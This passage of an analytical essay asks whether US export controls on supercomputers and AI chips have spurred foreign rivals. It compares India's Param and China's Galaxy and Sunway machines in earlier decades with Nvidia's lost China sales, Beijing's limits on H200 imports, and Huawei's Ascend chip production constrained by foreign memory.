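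The choice of parts explains much of why this took only four years. The first Param used transputers, British microprocessors with communication links built into each chip, so engineers could join hundreds of them fairly easily. Goodman and colleagues considered transputers very hard to control. The manufacturer had made more than a million, and its main distributor had offices in India. A few hundred of the chips gave a theoretical peak of several hundred Mflops, more than the Cray-1, which had once defined a supercomputer. The Param 8600 added an American processor, Intel's i860.

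Good software for such a machine was much harder to get than the hardware, and the Param's performance remained modest. American officials told GAO in 1998 that the series ran at about 2,000 MTOPS on American microprocessors, though India would not let them test it. By then, an Indian company could import a computer more than three times as fast without a licence.

The refusal probably explains why India funded the project and when it began, but engineers had good reasons to build such machines anyway. Parsytec, a German company, was building a parallel computer from transputers in the same years, even though Germany could buy any Cray it wanted. Without the refusal, India would quite possibly still have built something like the Param, but later and with less public money.

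The Soviet Union had to do without Western chips as well as Western computers. According to Goodman and colleagues, its factories never managed reliable mass production of chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, when Western chips had over a million. Soviet designers partly compensated by running many slow processors in parallel and writing better algorithms, which the Russian co-authors thought had worked very well for the most important jobs. But the Soviet industry did not become a competitor. An American official told GAO in 1998 that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, even though its designers had by then also used American microprocessors.

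The comparison with India is loose because the Soviet economy had other problems, but it suggests that a country denied finished computers can build its own fairly soon if it can buy the chips, and has a much harder time if it can't. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate US agency, said in its comments on GAO's report that the United States helped to create foreign availability by exporting computers and computer parts. The industry argues nearly the opposite, blaming foreign competition on refusals to export.

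### China's supercomputers

China's National University of Defense Technology completed its first Galaxy supercomputer in 1983. Western controls kept such machines out of China at the time, which is a plausible reason for starting the programme but a weaker one for continuing it. By 1998 China had built newer Galaxy computers and a second series, Dawning. GAO reported that both series used American technology and had started at about 2,500 MTOPS. China announced 13,000 MTOPS for its latest Galaxy, but American officials had not confirmed the figure. During those years Chinese buyers were also importing hundreds of American computers. Easier imports did not end the Galaxy programme, so lifting the remaining controls probably would not have ended it either.

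Chinese builders kept using foreign processors while they could get them. The Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest computer in November 2010, ran on Intel and Nvidia chips, and its successor, Tianhe-2, ran on Intel's. A separate Chinese programme was designing its own processors, and in 2011 it produced the Sunway BlueLight, a large machine that used no American processors.

In June 2016, little more than a year after the United States refused Intel's licence for the Tianhe-2 upgrade, another Sunway machine took first place in the world ranking. The Sunway TaihuLight had about 41,000 Chinese-designed processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test. Its success does not by itself show that refusing chips creates a rival, because processors take several years to design and this family was already in use in 2011. The refusal may still have brought the Sunway designers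 more money and attention.

The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is better evidence. The university had planned to install new Intel accelerators in 2015. After the refusal, it designed a replacement, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine entered the world ranking in 2018, still using its older Intel central processors. The refusal therefore delayed one computer by about three years. Intel also lost an order for tens of thousands of chips, and China made a part it would otherwise have bought.

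These machines had weaknesses that matter for AI chips too. On a second test, which depends heavily on the speed of memory access, TaihuLight was slower in 2016 than Tianhe-2, the machine it had overtaken. Chinese designers still needed foreign factories. TSMC in Taiwan made the processors that Phytium designed for Chinese supercomputers until the United States put Phytium on the Entity List in 2021. China built TaihuLight and Tianhe-2 for its own national centres, so neither machine took a foreign customer from an American company.

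### What Nvidia has lost

The sums at stake are far larger for AI chips. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported revenue of $17.1 billion from China and Hong Kong, 13 per cent of its total. After the government told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, the company wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter.

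The write-off is a real loss, but it came mostly from the sudden change in the rules. Few buyers outside China wanted H20s because so much of their arithmetic capacity was disabled, though one later bought about $650 million of them. A lower limit in 2023 would have reduced Nvidia's sales without leaving it with chips it couldn't sell.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the loss much higher. He told analysts in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion to the company and was growing by half each year, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). He was estimating what Nvidia might sell in an open market, and the figure was nearly three times its recent sales in China.

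The loss is hard to see in Nvidia's results since then. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026. That was 2 per cent of its revenue of $115.8 billion, which had doubled in a year. Nvidia then stopped these shipments, but still forecast that revenue would grow to about $130 billion in the next quarter, without counting any from Chinese data centres.

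One reason is that demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging by value in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. When memory and packaging are this scarce, a chip that Nvidia does not sell to Alibaba can go to an American company instead. Computer makers in the 1990s did not have other buyers waiting.

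Whether the remote-access rule of November 2026 reduces Nvidia's total revenue depends on how long demand for its chips exceeds supply. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, or 10 to 14 per cent of that revenue at its current rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, answered that the rule would not affect total revenue because the backlog of orders was so large. Jefferies may be right about which customers Nvidia will lose, and Kress about how quickly it can replace them, but the loss will begin to show in total revenue if supply catches up with demand.

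Nvidia's direct sales to China understate what it earns from Chinese demand, because Chinese companies also rent its chips in South-East Asia. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after the controls began, according to a JPMorgan figure cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. However, a billing address does not show where a chip goes, and many of these customers were surely not Chinese.

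Even Nvidia's share of the market inside China is in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* quotes Huang as saying that the company had "dropped to zero" there. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, or 34 per cent of the market. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included smuggled chips. Huang was presumably talking about Nvidia's main data-centre chips, while IDC may have included weaker models that need no licence.

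Sales of those weaker models could be large. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards by October 2026, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to a Reuters report cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia may not deliver all of them, and buyers on this scale rarely pay list price. But if it delivers even half, it will have kept a good part of the market that Huang said it had lost.

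### Beijing's refusals

In the 1990s Washington decided which American computers China could import, and Chinese buyers bought what they could. Now Beijing limits imports too. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large imports, two people told Reuters. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training AI models, and wanted companies to run the finished models on Chinese chips where possible.

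The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. A server with eight H200s cost roughly $300,000 in China in late 2025, so 600,000 chips would be worth over $20 billion, many times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the estimate is too high.

Chinese companies still want the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for an H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. Banned Blackwell servers cost over 20 million yuan. Few buyers would pay such prices if Huawei could supply an equivalent.

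Beijing is therefore mainly responsible for Nvidia's missing H200 sales, at least since Washington began to approve them. Critics of the controls can reply that Beijing distrusts American suppliers because Washington has cut off supplies before, much as Sun Microsystems had warned in the 1990s dispute. This is probably partly true, but China also built up its electric car, battery and solar panel industries with heavy state support, without an American embargo to prompt it. The H200 episode shows that lifting a control may not bring customers back once their government has decided to do without the product.

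### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei released the first version of the software for its Ascend AI chips in 2018, a year before the United States blacklisted the company and four years before the general controls on AI chips. As with the Sunway processors, the controls did not start the programme. But they did bring it customers. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent. Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon together held another 19 per cent of the market. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei estimates it now outsells Nvidia in China, though the company published no figures to support this.

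Huawei's output has also grown faster than expected. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports an estimate that Huawei shipped about 507,000 AI chips in 2024. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* described a plan to raise production in 2026 to as many as 1.6 million dies, enough for about 800,000 chips if each uses two, as Huawei's recent ones do. Epoch AI now expects about 1.5 million chips that year.

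These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI compares the two companies' total output by converting every chip into the number of H100s with the same arithmetic capacity. By this measure, Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Adding the other Chinese makers might raise that to 6 or 7 per cent, if their chips are about as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, which is about ten days' revenue for Nvidia's data-centre business.

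Much of Huawei's production also depends on foreign parts, as India's Param did. Investigators who took apart Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. Memory is now the tightest limit on production. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 output roughly as follows.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
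| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from stock or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 240,000 of the chips, about one in six, have high-bandwidth memory made in China. The rest use memory that was smuggled or that came from a stock of about 13 million foreign stacks, which Chinese companies bought in late 2024 before the American restriction took effect. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026 and calls its smuggling figures speculative.

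Manufacturing is a second limit on the processors. Without EUV machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

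Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. It sells a system of 384 and plans one of 8,192, while Nvidia's standard system links 72. Huawei's chips also compare better on memory bandwidth, which matters most for running a trained model. At likely prices, a 950DT gives about as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. This helps explain DeepSeek's plan, reported in The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

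Training on Huawei's Ascend chips is harder. When DeepSeek tried it, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Even so, the controls may do most to create a rival by improving Huawei's software. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI developers used it and reported its faults. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips now do the same for Huawei, which they might never have done if they could have bought Blackwells.

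### What would settle the argument

The best figures on each side measure different things. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to hold 86 per cent of a $67 billion home market for AI chips by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Both forecasts could come true, because Chinese companies might supply most of a protected home market that still lacked computing power.

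GAO's old test of foreign availability gives a mixed result. Huawei's 950DT does over three times as much arithmetic as the H20 and has about the same memory bandwidth, so a ban on the H20 no longer denies China a chip of that quality. The ban still reduces how many such chips China can get, because Huawei cannot meet demand. Nothing made in China yet matches the H200, let alone Blackwell. The law's definition of foreign availability also covered what a buyer could import from third countries, and no other country offers China a supply of comparable chips.

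Huawei's foreign memory should be gone by 2027, so its production that year will help show what effect the controls have had. If output falls, the growth of the past two years will have depended a good deal on foreign parts, and the restriction on memory will look effective. If output keeps rising on Chinese memory, there will be a much stronger case that controls sped up the growth of a Chinese industry. Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese memory production will grow quickly and that the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more from about 2028. Even in Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 per cent as much computing power as Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

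Foreign sales would be the clearest sign of a true rival. In the 1990s neither the Param nor the Galaxy took enough foreign business for American manufacturers to notice. Huawei has been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but one of its chairmen, Eric Xu, says it has no plans for large exports because it cannot satisfy customers at home. Malaysian companies now need a licence for Nvidia's best chips. If they turn to Huawei because they cannot get one, that will be the first good example of what the computer makers complained about, that controls cost American companies sales and help foreign rivals grow.
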